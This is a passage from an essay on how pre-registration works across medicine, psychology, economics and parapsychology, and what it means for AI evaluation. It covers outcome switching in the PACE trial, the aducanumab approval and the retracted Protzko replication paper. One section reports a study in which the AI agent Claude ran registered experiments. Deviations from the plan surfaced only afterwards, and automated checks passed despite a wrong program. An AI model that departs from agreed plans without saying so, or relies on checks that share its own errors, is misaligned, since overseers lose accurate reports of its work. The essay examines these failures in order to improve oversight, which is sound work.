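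In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If they had been free to call that outcome primary, as many as 14 trials, or 56%, could have reported success, almost exactly the earlier rate. So the later researchers had plenty of chances to switch outcomes, but we don't know how often the earlier ones did.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The later trials tested the treatment against a placebo in 64% of cases, compared with 60% for the earlier ones, so the comparisons had not become tougher. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

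Differences in what the trials measured explain little of the gap. About half of the earlier trials judged treatments by intermediate signs such as blood pressure or artery width, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. A drug can improve these signs without preventing heart attacks. But even among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, 7 of 14 earlier ones showed a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones, based on a rough sorting of Kaplan and Irvin's list.

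Timing is a more serious objection to crediting the registry. Twelve of the later trials received their first funding before the 1997 law that created ClinicalTrials.gov, so the researchers can't have registered them at the outset. They had presumably chosen their primary outcomes in a protocol years before registering, and registration at most made those choices harder to abandon. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design can't establish a cause.

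Other comparisons in medicine have had mixed results. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* reports that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely as unregistered ones to favour the drug, perhaps because researchers registered their most promising trials early. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) summarises further medical studies. One found no difference in outcomes, while two others, on treatments in Cochrane reviews and on orthodontics, found larger effects in unregistered trials.

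### Registered Reports and ordinary registrations in psychology

*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) describes several comparisons from psychology. The widest gap is between ordinary articles and Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results exist. Scheel and colleagues (2021) looked at the first hypothesis tested in each article and found that authors reported support for it in 96% of ordinary articles and 44% of Registered Reports.

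A true success rate of 96% is hard to believe, because tests with 80% power would support only 80% of hypotheses even if every one were correct. Scheel and colleagues counted partial support as success, which accounts for some of the excess, but much of the rest must come from selection by authors or journals.

Journals could in principle produce the whole gap by not publishing failures. If 44% of all psychology studies succeed and every success is published, about 97% of failures would have to go unpublished for successes to make up 96% of the literature. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a study of antidepressant trials in which 98% of positive trials were published but only 48% of negative ones were. At those rates, successes would make up only about 62% of published psychology studies. So either psychologists leave a far larger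 share of failures unpublished than antidepressant researchers do, or they also adjust their hypotheses and analyses. The remaining possibility is that authors choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they already doubt, such as a famous result they want to check.

Weaker work doesn't seem to explain the lower success rate of Registered Reports. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 Registered Reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the Registered Reports much higher for rigour and found no difference in novelty or creativity.

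Most registered studies, however, are not Registered Reports, and nobody has to approve their plans. Van den Akker and colleagues looked only at this weaker form of registration. They took 193 psychology studies that had earned a prize or a journal badge for registration, and matched each with an unregistered article from the same year that cited similar work. The success rates were 69% for the registered studies and 68% for the unregistered ones.

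This result is weaker evidence that pre-registration fails than it seems. If the unregistered rate is 68%, the 99% confidence interval includes registered rates from about 55% to 79%. Van den Akker and colleagues also had to count results differently in the two groups. For registered studies, they counted only results that matched a registered hypothesis. For unregistered studies, hypotheses were hard to identify, so they counted nearly every result not labelled as a check or an exploration. Including minor results probably lowered the unregistered rate, which could hide a real difference.

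The registered studies did differ in other ways. 55% of them based the sample size on a power analysis, compared with 23% of unregistered studies, and their median sample was 216 instead of 116. Writing a plan may prompt people to work out how much data they need. More careful researchers may also be more likely to register.

### A registration without a plan

Economists treat registering a trial and writing a pre-analysis plan as separate steps, while psychologists usually combine them. On the American Economic Association's registry, researchers must briefly describe their trial, but the plan, which sets out the hypotheses and how they will test them, is optional. About half of researchers attach one.

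Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) used this difference in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, for which they collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomized trials in 15 leading journals. Researchers had registered 83 of the trials before the trials ended, and 44 of those 83 had a pre-analysis plan.

Brodeur and colleagues looked for a surplus of results just above the threshold for statistical significance, rather than comparing success rates. At the 5% level, that threshold is 1.96 standard errors from zero. If authors don't search for significant results and journals don't prefer them, about as many results should fall just above the threshold as just below. A surplus suggests that at least one of these is happening.

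Brodeur and colleagues found that registration alone made no detectable difference. Among results within half a standard error of the significance threshold, those from registered trials were 2 percentage points less likely to be significant than those from unregistered trials, a gap well within what chance would produce. Pre-analysis plans seemed to matter more. Among registered trials, the share of these results that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower for trials with a plan than for those without. They also estimated how much more likely significant results were to be published than non-significant ones.

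| Trials | How many times likelier a significant result is to be published |
|---|---|
| Unregistered | 1.67 |
| Registered | 1.65 |
| Registered, without a plan | 2.09 |
| Registered, with a plan | 1.38 |

Brodeur and colleagues call their comparison of plans exploratory because it was not in their own plan. It uses only 83 articles, and the effect disappeared at the 10% significance level. They also defined registration loosely, counting anyone who registered before the trial ended. Only 29 articles met the stricter standard of registering before the trial began.

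They also warn that plans might work less well if journals made them compulsory. Economists who now attach a plan voluntarily may be the ones who intend to follow it, and researchers who had to write one might write something vague.

### Two comparisons from 2026

Parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities, is an unusually good test case for pre-registration. If no such abilities exist, every positive result is a false positive, and honestly run tests at the 5% level should produce one about 5% of the time.

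Since 2012, the University of Edinburgh's Koestler Parapsychology Unit has run a registry that reviews study plans before accepting them. The reviewers have asked for changes to almost every submission, and researchers can't alter or withdraw a plan once testing starts. Wiseman and Watt compared 100 hypotheses from this registry with 204 from unregistered experiments in the same journals. Researchers reported support for 16% of the registered hypotheses and 47% of the unregistered ones.

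Some of this gap reflects differences in publication rather than registration. The unregistered group contains only published experiments, while the registered group includes unpublished results that researchers sent to the registry. Wiseman and Watt also describe their analysis as exploratory.

Even 16% is well above 5%. Registration can't prevent participants from picking up ordinary clues to the answer or fix a poor method of randomizing. Also, 15 of the registry's 53 confirmatory studies had posted no results. If those studies had the usual number of hypotheses and supported none of them, the rate would fall only to about 11%.

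In an older scheme, the share of hypotheses supported was closer to 5%. From 1976 to 1992, the *European Journal of Parapsychology* reviewed some papers before their authors collected data (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019, *Registered reports*). Authors reported support for 8.4% of the hypotheses in those papers, compared with 28.4% in the journal's other papers.

Sports science has a much looser system of preregistration. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,006 articles from 19 journals in 2024. Authors had registered 10% of the studies. Among articles with a hypothesis, 61 of 134 registered studies (46%) fully supported it, compared with 608 of 1,072 unregistered studies (57%).

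The 11-point difference that Bennett and colleagues found looks modest, but not negligible by the standard they had set. When they calculated their sample size beforehand, they assumed that a difference of about 10 points would be practically meaningful. They call the difference negligible because Cramér's V, a standard measure of association, was only 0.07, but Cramér's V tends to be small when one group is much larger than the other, as it is here.

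They then compared the registered papers with their registrations. Of the 134 papers, 80 had no hypothesis in the registration and 13 had a different one. Only about 30% therefore tested a hypothesis recorded in advance, so the 11-point difference is weak evidence of what would happen if all papers did.

### Why the comparisons don't isolate registration

The table includes two more psychology comparisons that van den Akker and colleagues describe, one by Schäfer and Schwarz and one by Toth and colleagues. Both mixed Registered Reports with ordinary registrations.

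| Comparison | Success rate, registered | Success rate, unregistered | What counted | Did outsiders approve the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and Irvin, heart disease | 8% | 57% | Primary outcome | The funder took part in most later trials |
| Scheel and colleagues, psychology | 44% | 96% | First hypothesis | Yes |
| Schäfer and Schwarz, psychology | 64% | 79% | Main result | In some studies |
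| Toth and colleagues, psychology | 48% | 66% | Formally stated hypotheses | In some studies |
| van den Akker and colleagues, psychology | 69% | 68% | Nearly all hypotheses | No |
| Bennett and colleagues, sports science | 46% | 57% | Full support for the article's hypotheses | Not required |
| Wiseman and Watt, parapsychology | 16% | 47% | Formal hypotheses | Yes |
| Wiseman and colleagues, parapsychology | 8% | 28% | Formal hypotheses | Yes |

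The largest gaps are mostly in studies where someone else reviewed the plan, and the gap vanishes where nobody did. But the last column isn't enough to conclude that outside approval explains this pattern, because the counting rules also change from row to row. Those rules matter a great deal, since the success rate for unregistered psychology articles alone ranges from 66% to 96%.

None of these researchers could randomly assign people to register. People who choose to register may be more careful or study topics with smaller effects. Registered Reports also involve earlier review and a promise of publication, so their low success rate can't be attributed to the registered plan alone.

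Changes in registration rules offer a better test, because they affect careful and careless researchers alike. Brodeur and colleagues mention two studies of such changes. Fang and Humphreys (2015) compared p-values in medical journals before and after registration became a requirement, and found no change near the significance cutoffs. Oostrom (2022) found that registration requirements for drug trials reduced sponsorship bias, the tendency of trials to favour the sponsor's product. These findings are compatible, because a requirement to register could make it harder for a company to hide an unwelcome trial while doing little to stop researchers from adjusting an analysis.

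### How often papers depart from their plans

Registration can hardly change results if researchers don't follow their plans. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, reporting guidelines that allow researchers to change outcomes if they disclose and explain the change. *COMPare* counted disclosed changes as correct but still found discrepancies in 58 of 67 trials (87%).

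That percentage includes some minor lapses, but 13 of the 67 trials left out at least one planned primary outcome altogether. The trials correctly reported 76% of planned primary outcomes and 55% of secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without disclosing that these were new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

If discrepancies were only oversights, they should not favour one kind of result. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 studies, in which the typical study found changes to primary outcomes in 31% of trials. Eight of those studies also looked at the effect on significance, and found that the changes favoured significant results in half the trials. The reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate, because they often could not see all the outcomes researchers had measured.

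Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 they received. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. Some editors did not accept the standard their journals had endorsed. The *New England Journal* replied that it used its own judgment about which outcomes to report, and *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching was acceptable if it didn't affect the main results. But a journal that refuses corrections doesn't necessarily publish the worst reports. Trials in the *New England Journal* had correctly reported 96% of their primary outcomes, the best record of the five journals.

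Psychologists depart from their plans too. Bennett and colleagues cite a check of 459 registered studies, of which 52% omitted registered hypotheses and 57% added new ones. Van den Akker and colleagues' 193 studies appear to come from the same collection. They could count only registered hypotheses whose results appeared in the paper, so the 69% excludes any that authors dropped. If authors mostly drop hypotheses that failed, the true success rate was lower.

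Many plans are also too vague to violate, like the earlier prediction that a treatment will "improve health". A vague plan can therefore have a better compliance record than a precise one. Brodeur and colleagues cite an analysis of 195 pre-analysis plans by Ofosu and Posner, who concluded that the plans were not comprehensive enough to serve their purpose.

### Who reads the registration

Reviewers could catch many of these departures, but most seem not to check for them. Bennett and colleagues cite a study of 201 registered articles with published peer reviews in *PLOS* journals. Only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the registration, and 10% discussed how it related to the manuscript. Some may have checked it without saying so.

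Economists' reports of their own habits are more encouraging. In *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics*, Imai, Toussaert and colleagues (2025) surveyed 519 researchers, and 70% said they checked registrations at least some of the time when reviewing. The two findings come from different fields, but they don't conflict. If 70% of reviewers each checked one paper in four, about 18% of reviews would include a check.

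Imai and colleagues also found that economists trust a significant result more if the authors registered the test. If nobody has compared the plan with the paper, readers are giving that extra trust without knowing whether the authors followed the plan. Even a small chance that the authors changed the rule greatly weakens the evidence from a success, as the earlier calculation with the fitted floor showed.

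People probably don't check mainly because it takes so much work. Goldacre and colleagues needed one to seven hours for each trial, with a second person verifying the work and a senior colleague repeating it.

### Comparing plans with papers automatically

Language models could make this checking much less laborious. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool that compares a registration with the resulting paper. The user chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or the primary outcome. The software divides both documents into passages and finds those closest in meaning to each item. A language model then judges whether the two documents agree, and the tool displays the exact passages behind each judgment.

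Cummins and colleagues think ordinary chatbots are too unreliable for comparing the two documents. They cite a classification experiment in which formatting changes as small as a colon shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A chatbot's mistake in one answer can also affect its later answers in the same conversation. For example, after wrongly reporting that the hypotheses differ, it may be more likely to report that the analyses differ too. Uploading an unpublished manuscript may also break a reviewer's promise of confidentiality, which is why RegCheck can run entirely on the user's own computer.

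The quoted passages make it easy to dismiss a false alarm but offer less protection against an omission. If the software fails to retrieve the sentence that names a dropped outcome, or the user never asks about outcomes, the user won't see the problem. The tool also can't tell whether researchers had already seen their data when they wrote the plan. Cummins and colleagues demonstrate it on an invented trial and say that they are still evaluating its accuracy.

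### Which features carry the benefit

Specific plans have the most direct support, because Brodeur and colleagues compared registrations with and without a plan in the same journals. The sports-science registrations also support specific plans, since a registration with no hypothesis can't prevent anyone from choosing one later. But the evidence from economics is exploratory, and researchers who write detailed plans may simply be more disciplined.

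The effects of outside checking and guaranteed publication are harder to separate, because Registered Reports provide both. The Edinburgh registry helps a little, because it reviews plans strictly but doesn't promise publication, and its registered studies still had a much lower success rate than unregistered ones. However, it also posts results that no journal has published, which provides some of the same benefit as guaranteed publication. Wiseman and Watt conclude that registries reduce questionable practices only when they involve substantial scrutiny and transparency. That conclusion is stronger than the data support, but it is consistent with what happened in medicine, where registration was compulsory and researchers still switched outcomes in journals that had promised to stop them.

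Strict review also takes a lot of work. The Edinburgh registry has handled only about 100 studies since 2012, and Wiseman and Watt doubt that the large psychology registries could review every plan. They suggest small registries for particular fields. It would take less work for journals to require at least one reviewer to compare the plan with the paper, as Bennett and colleagues recommend.

### What is known for AI evaluation

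Computer scientists are newer to pre-registration. Besançon, Nosek and colleagues (2024) write in *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research* that it is still far from normal among data visualization researchers, although it would suit tests of how well a system or algorithm performs. They also registered the exact prompts they would use to have a language model summarise a panel discussion. They then had to add a sentence to one prompt so that the summary would name the speakers, and they reported the change.

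The evidence on AI evaluation discussed so far comes from individual projects. Zhou, Xun and Khurdi each registered predictions about AI models and reported that important predictions had failed. Registered AI studies with unwelcome results can therefore reach readers, but three projects can't show how often that happens, or what the same researchers would have reported without a registered plan.

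A more recent project shows how compliance can go wrong when an AI system does the research. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports a series of registered studies that the AI agent Claude designed, ran and wrote up under a human author's direction. The studies measured how well language models can audit work they did not produce. The paper discloses several deviations found only afterwards, such as a spending limit that was narrower in practice than in the plan.

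One study in the project used the wrong program for 384 readings, yet every automated check passed. Each check compared the code across conditions and found it identical, because every condition used the same wrong program. According to the paper, a language model reviewing such work can miss the errors that look right to a language model. Software that compares plans with results would also miss a mistake that was already in the plan.

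Of the features that seem to matter in other fields, registered AI evaluations are strongest on specificity. Zhang and Bronder, for example, locked far more detail than most psychologists register. Outside checking is rarer, and the Chatbot Arena episode showed that developers don't have to publish every score.

AI evaluators could also measure the effect of registration more directly than psychologists or medical researchers can. An organiser could randomly assign teams to register their floors or not, let each team report whether its program passed, and then test every program on new questions. If registration works, a smaller share of the passing programs should fall below their floors on the new questions in the registered group than in the unregistered group. Medical researchers would have to repeat whole trials to learn the same thing.

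## How is the discipline weakened in research studies?

Researchers often depart from their registered plans. Some departures are trivial and others change the conclusion, so counting them doesn't show how much harm each one does. In three prominent studies, experienced researchers filed detailed plans before seeing their results, but the plans still didn't settle what the results meant.

### PACE: a threshold loosened late

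Sense About Science USA's *PACE* (2016) describes the PACE trial as the largest ever treatment trial for chronic fatigue syndrome, an illness whose main symptom is lasting, disabling fatigue. British investigators randomly assigned 641 adults to four groups. Everyone could see a specialist doctor, and the control group got nothing more. A second group also had cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which addressed their fears about activity. A third had graded exercise therapy (GET), in which they gradually exercised more under supervision. The fourth learned to limit their activity and did no better than the controls.

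The PACE trial investigators published their protocol in 2007, including a four-part definition of recovery. Their 2013 paper, *Recovery from chronic fatigue syndrome after treatments given in the PACE trial*, reported recovery rates using a looser definition. Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues compared the two definitions in *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome* (2018).

| Part of the definition | Protocol, 2007 | Published paper, 2013 |
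|---|---|---|
| Physical function, rated by the patient from 0 to 100 | At least 85 | At least 60 |
| Fatigue questionnaire with 11 items | No more than 3 items worse than before the illness | A score of 18 or less out of 33 |
| Patient's rating of the change in their health | "Very much better" | "Much better" or "very much better" |
| Diagnosis | Patient meets none of three definitions of the illness | Patient no longer meets the trial's own definition, or has fewer than 6 items worse, or scores above 65 for physical function |

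To enter the trial, patients had to score 65 or less for physical function. A patient could join with a score of 65, decline to 60, and meet that part of the new definition of recovery. A score of 60 is close to the average for people with moderate heart failure and below the 75 that the protocol normally required for a patient to count as merely improved.

The fatigue scores overlapped too. To join, patients had to report at least 6 of the 11 items as worse than before the illness. Each item scores from 0 to 3, with 1 for no change and 2 for "more than" before. A patient with six items at 2 and five at 1 would total 17, which already met the fatigue requirement for recovery. They would still have had to meet the other requirements, including rating their health as at least "much better".

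Wilshire and colleagues recalculated the results under the original definition, using data the investigators had released after a freedom of information request.

| Group | Recovered, protocol definition | Recovered, published definition |
|---|---|---|
| CBT | 7% | 22% |
| GET | 4% | 22% |
| Control | 3% | 7% |

The differences among the groups were not significant under the protocol definition (p = 0.14). Under the published definition, both therapies did significantly better than the control treatment, and the investigators reported that at least a fifth of patients recovered with them.

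Under the looser definition of recovery, the gap between CBT and the control group grew from 4 percentage points to 15. A looser definition doesn't automatically favour a treatment, because it lets more people in every group count as recovered. Perhaps the therapies gave a fair number of patients modest relief, at least by their own account, which only the lower cutoff detected. That would be worth reporting, but few people would call it recovery.

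The investigators had also changed the trial's primary outcome. The protocol specified the percentage of patients who improved, but in May 2010, several months after data collection ended, the investigators switched to average scores for fatigue and physical function. Wilshire and colleagues calculated the original outcome and found that 20% of the CBT group, 21% of the GET group and 10% of the controls had improved. The p-values for the comparisons with the control group were 0.015 for CBT and 0.010 for GET.

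Whether those results count as significant depends on the correction for multiple comparisons. With the six comparisons listed in the protocol, the cutoff is 0.05/6, or about 0.008, and neither therapy meets it. With the five listed in a later analysis plan, the cutoff is 0.010, and GET just meets it. The protocol didn't specify a correction method, so Wilshire and colleagues had to take one from the later plan. Their conclusion about improvement is therefore less secure than the one about recovery, where no pair of groups came close to a convincing difference.

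### The PACE investigators' defence

The investigators said they had changed the primary outcome before examining any outcome data, and the definition of recovery before analysing recovery. They argued that healthy people's scores vary more than they had thought, that there is no agreed definition of recovery, and that their original definition was "too stringent to capture clinically meaningful recovery". They also pointed out that the new recovery rates resembled those in some earlier trials. After Wilshire and colleagues published their reanalysis, the investigators replied that it gave no convincing reason to change their conclusions.

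The original definition may well have been too strict. But the only evidence Wilshire and colleagues could find for this was the low recovery rate in the trial itself, which could also mean that few patients recovered. If there is no agreed definition, that is a reason to keep the one chosen before the trial.

The timing of the changes in PACE is also less reassuring than it seems. Patients and therapists knew who was getting which treatment, so staff could form an impression of the results without looking at the data. The investigators have not said when they changed the definition of recovery. If they changed it after their main paper appeared in 2011, they had already published the average scores for two of the definition's four parts.

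The trial's investigators could have avoided most of the dispute by reporting results under the protocol definition first, with results under the looser one beside them and the reason for the change. Anyone who compared the protocol with the 2013 paper could see that the cutoffs had changed, but nobody outside the trial could tell how much the change mattered without the patients' data.

### Aducanumab: a stopping rule set aside

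Many trials have a futility rule, which stops the trial when success becomes unlikely. On 21 March 2019, Biogen (2019) announced that it and its partner Eisai were ending ENGAGE and EMERGE, two large trials of aducanumab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease. An independent committee had applied the futility analysis to pooled data from about the first half of the patients and found that the trials would probably miss their primary endpoint.

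Later that year, Biogen said that it would apply for approval after all. According to NeurologyLive's *Aducanumab Heads to the FDA After Biogen Analysis Proves Positive*, it had analysed a larger set of data from EMERGE that included three more months of treatment. The primary outcome in both trials was the change over 78 weeks in a score for memory and everyday functioning, on which a higher number means a worse condition. The results for the high dose were:

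| Trial | Difference from placebo | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMERGE | −0.39 (22% less decline) | −0.69 to −0.09 | 0.012 |
| ENGAGE | +0.03 (2% more decline) | −0.26 to +0.33 | 0.833 |

Overriding a futility rule doesn't necessarily raise the false-positive rate. The rule can only stop a trial early for failure, so ignoring it gives a useless drug no more chances to pass than it would have had without the rule. The false-positive rate stays within its planned limit if the statisticians set the threshold for the final test without assuming that early stops would remove some false positives.

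The disagreement between the trials was more serious. The FDA usually expects two successful trials. If a drug does nothing, each trial has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in its favour, so a useless drug would pass both about once in 1,600 attempts. If one success out of two were enough, it would pass about once in 20. Averaging the two aducanumab results equally gives a difference of about −0.18, with an interval from −0.39 to +0.03, which includes zero.

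Pink Sheet's *Biogen's Aducanumab* describes the FDA's case for relying on EMERGE. The agency suggested that ENGAGE might have failed because of an imbalance in patients whose disease progressed unusually fast, and because changes to the dosing rules affected the two trials differently. Either explanation could be right, and the gap between the two results is just about large enough to be significant at the 5% level, so there may have been something to explain. But the FDA offered these explanations after it knew that ENGAGE had failed, and the natural way to test them is to run another trial. The FDA's own statisticians disagreed with the agency's case and asked for a new trial. Pharmacy Times' *FDA Committee Does Not Recommend Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease* reports that their review concluded that "at best" the evidence came from EMERGE alone.

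In November 2020, the FDA put the question to a committee of outside experts. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* reports that the agency's neurologists presented their review at the meeting, but its statisticians were not given time to present theirs. The experts had read the statistical review anyway and found it convincing. Only one of the 11 thought EMERGE was strong enough to demonstrate efficacy. Ten voted against accepting it as the main evidence that the drug worked, and one was uncertain.

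The FDA approved aducanumab on 7 June 2021 under accelerated approval, which lets the agency rely on a substitute measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The substitute was the removal of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Both trials had chosen a different measure as their primary outcome.

Emerson (2022) noted in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab in Alzheimer's Disease* that the decision had already markedly increased rates for Medicare, the US public insurer for older people. Later that year, Medicare restricted coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials. Biogen gave up aducanumab in 2024 and ended the follow-up trial that the FDA had required, so nobody knows whether the drug slows the disease.

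In this case, the companies had announced the stop and the statisticians' objections were on the FDA's website before the vote, so outsiders didn't need to detect anything. The futility rule could end the trials, but the regulator was still free to weigh the later data as it liked.

### Protzko and colleagues: a plan for a different claim

In November 2023, *Nature Human Behaviour* published "High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable", by John Protzko and 16 colleagues. Four laboratories had each contributed four new findings. The lab that made a finding tested it again in a large confirmatory study, and then all four labs tried to replicate it. According to the Center for Open Science's *The Reforms Are Working*, effects in the independent replications were on average 97% as large as in the confirmatory studies, compared with about 50% in earlier projects.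 The paper credited practices such as large samples and pre-registration. Protzko's co-authors included Brian Nosek and Leif Nelson, two of the best-known advocates of registration.

The paper stated that the authors had registered all its analyses, both for the individual studies and for the whole project. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer disputed this in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*. They found that the project's registered question was whether effects shrink merely because scientists investigate them. Jonathan Schooler, who led one of the labs, had suggested that observing an effect might somehow weaken it. The labs found no such decline, and the paper put most of the registered analyses in its supplement. The registered plan didn't mention a replication rate or include a method for calculating one.

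Jessica Hullman (2023), in *Of course it's preregistered. Just give me a sec*, examined the project's public files. A 2018 plan described an analysis that ended up in the paper's appendix, and a 2019 plan listed exploratory analyses that the paper didn't include. The authors uploaded the code for their main results about a year later.

The missing definition mattered because researchers can reasonably count replications in several ways. The authors counted a success whenever a replication was significant in the predicted direction, even if it disagreed with the confirmatory study. They included labs' replications of their own findings, and they combined repeated tests of the same finding with tests of different ones. Each choice is defensible, but readers couldn't tell whether the authors had made it before seeing the results.

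The journal later asked Hullman to review the paper as part of its investigation. The published version said that the labs had to register their pilot studies too, although an early draft had said that each lab could decide whether to do so. Hullman (2024), *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, reports finding only a handful of those registrations. The pilots matter because the labs used them to choose the 16 findings. If a lab piloted 40 ideas and submitted the four strongest, a high replication rate would show that the lab could recognise a strong effect, which it might have done just as well without registering anything.

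The journal retracted the paper on 24 September 2024. *Decline and Fall* (Smut Clyde, 2024) reproduces the notice, in which the editors also say the authors chose measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. All the authors agreed to the retraction because their statements about registration were wrong, but they rejected the editors' other concerns. The editors invited them to submit a new manuscript.

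The authors had some reason to treat the two questions as one. In the Center for Open Science's *The Decline Effect*, Nosek recalls that the labs designed the project in 2013 to test whether effects would still shrink once researchers removed the usual causes, such as p-hacking and small samples. If effects don't shrink, replications will tend to succeed. But Nosek wrote this account after the results were in, and even a plan to measure shrinkage doesn't define a successful replication. The project also had no comparison group of labs working without these precautions, so even careful registration couldn't have allowed it to show that the precautions caused the high replication rate.

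Anyone could have found the mismatch by opening the registration and searching for the measure in the paper's title. The journal's original reviewers evidently didn't. Hullman suggests that the authors' reputation may have made checking seem unnecessary.

### Smaller weaknesses

A registration can also become much weaker even if nobody changes a threshold, overrides a rule or makes a false statement. The table lists five ways this happens and how well an outsider can detect each.

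| Weakness | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The floor is too low | How often a system that ought to fail would pass | Whether the team knew this |
| The wording is vague | Whether two people who apply the plan to the same data reach the same verdict | What the team originally meant |
| The team files several plans and reports one | Whether the registry holds similar plans by the same people | Private plans and plans in other registries |
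| Pilot data have nearly settled the result | Whether any of the data are older than the plan | Trial runs that nobody recorded |
| The plan is too long to check | Whether it states the decision rule in one place | Departures that nobody has time to find |

Suppose our team has a program that is 78% accurate and wants to show that a new version is better. The team registers a threshold of 75% on 500 questions. The old version would pass about 95% of the time, so a pass is almost no evidence of improvement. Anyone who knows the old version's accuracy can calculate this from the plan, just as readers could calculate how likely chance was to meet the 53% threshold in the food-diary experiment.

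A single undefined word can make a plan vague. If the plan says that the program must answer 80% of "valid" questions correctly, the team can still drop 15 awkward questions after seeing the score, because it never defined "valid".

A short plan can still be specific. Simonsohn (2024), in *A Hidden Confound in a Psych Methods Pre-registrations Critique*, discusses an article that rated 300 plans for how informative they were. The lowest-rated plan written with the AsPredicted template, for a study of whether circling the word "we" instead of "I" improves people's memory for where things are, scored 8 out of 100. Simonsohn summarised its hypothesis, outcome measure, two conditions, analysis and sample size in 49 words. According to Simonsohn, these details rule out all four of the freedoms that raised the false-positive rate to 61% in the simulations with Simmons and Nelson, though the plan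 left open whether to exclude any participants. Simonsohn helped design AsPredicted and so has an interest in defending its plans, but readers can check the argument by comparing the summary with the four freedoms.

Filing several plans, like running several tests, raises the chance that one will pass by luck. Suppose a team builds eight versions of its program, all 78% accurate, and files a separate plan for each, with a passing threshold of 80% and a separate set of 500 new questions. Each version has about a 15% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is about 73%. The team can then publish that result with a link to a pre-registered plan that it followed exactly. AsPredicted tries to prevent this by flagging plans that are too similar and by linking plans for similar studies filed within days of each other. A team could avoid the links by waiting longer, though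 the similarity check might still catch it.

A pilot causes the most trouble when its data count toward the final result. Suppose a team tries its program on 300 questions, gets 249 right, and then registers a minimum of 400 correct out of 500, including those 300. The program now needs only 151 correct answers on the remaining 200 questions. If its true accuracy is 78%, it has about an 83% chance of passing, compared with 15% if all 500 questions were new. The plan's date is genuine and falls before most people would consider the test finished, so readers can discover the problem only if the team publishes the date of each run.

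The article that Simonsohn criticises had a registered plan of 6,247 words, about 1,000 more than the whole of *False-Positive Psychology*. Simonsohn argues that people will read a plan alongside the paper only if it is short, and compares long plans to terms of service. Despite its length, the article's plan didn't mention that most of the Open Science Framework plans in the sample came from a contest that paid researchers $1,000 for publishing a study whose plan had passed a screening for detail. Those plans were therefore bound to look more informative than the AsPredicted ones. The article's authors replied that this problem didn't affect their paper's other contributions.

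Simonsohn's advice is hard to follow in an AI evaluation, because the team has to lock prompts, code and settings that may run to thousands of lines. But the team can put the floor, the test and the verdict rule on one page and attach the rest as hashed files. Most readers need only that page, and anyone who suspects a change can compare the files by computer.

### Keeping a bad rule because it was registered

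Researchers can also do harm by following a registered rule they should have abandoned. The Psychonomic Society's *You must tug that thread* warns that even a well-designed reform can backfire if its supporters oversell it. Reformers respond to incentives like everyone else, and if journals and readers treat registration as a gold standard, authors have a reason to protect the registered result instead of investigating oddities in the data.

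Replication Index's *Open Science Requires Open Admission of Mistakes* (2026) gives a possible example from a study of the Implicit Association Test, which uses the speed at which people sort words or pictures to infer attitudes they may not admit to. The researchers had registered a clear criterion for declaring the test valid, but their statistical model treated everything that two versions of the test had in common as a sign of validity. The critic objects that scores on both versions also reflect things unrelated to attitudes, perhaps including skill at switching between sorting rules. If so, the test could meet the criterion without being valid. This criticism had been in print since 2021, so the researchers could have registered a second model that allowed for it and reported both.

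The futility rule for aducanumab may also have been bad. Pooling the two trials makes sense if the drug works about equally well in both. If it was working in EMERGE but not in ENGAGE, as the FDA later argued, the poor results from one trial could make the other look hopeless. By following the rule, the companies cut short the only trial that might have succeeded, and the later argument was about incomplete data. A rule that judged each trial separately would have allowed the committee to stop ENGAGE and let EMERGE finish.

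A bad rule is more dangerous when it produces a pass. Suppose a team registers a limit of 1% for harmful answers, tests the program on 500 questions, all in English, and the program passes. Before release, a colleague tries 100 questions in Spanish and gets six harmful answers. The team should report that the program met the registered threshold, but releasing it on that basis would be reckless. The team should hold the program back, record why, and register a new test that includes Spanish.

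Holding back a program that passed needs much less justification than releasing one that failed, because it can't turn a failure into a success. This assumes the team wanted the program to pass. A company testing a competitor's product may hope it fails, and in that case an unplanned search for harmful answers in other languages deserves the same suspicion as dropping 15 questions from the test.

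## What happens when the author of a threshold can rewrite it?

The PACE investigators and the makers of aducanumab wrote their rules for particular trials, so anyone could later compare the rules with the results. The largest AI companies have written threshold documents that are meant to last for years and apply to one model after another. These documents, usually called frontier safety frameworks, list dangerous capabilities a model might have and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

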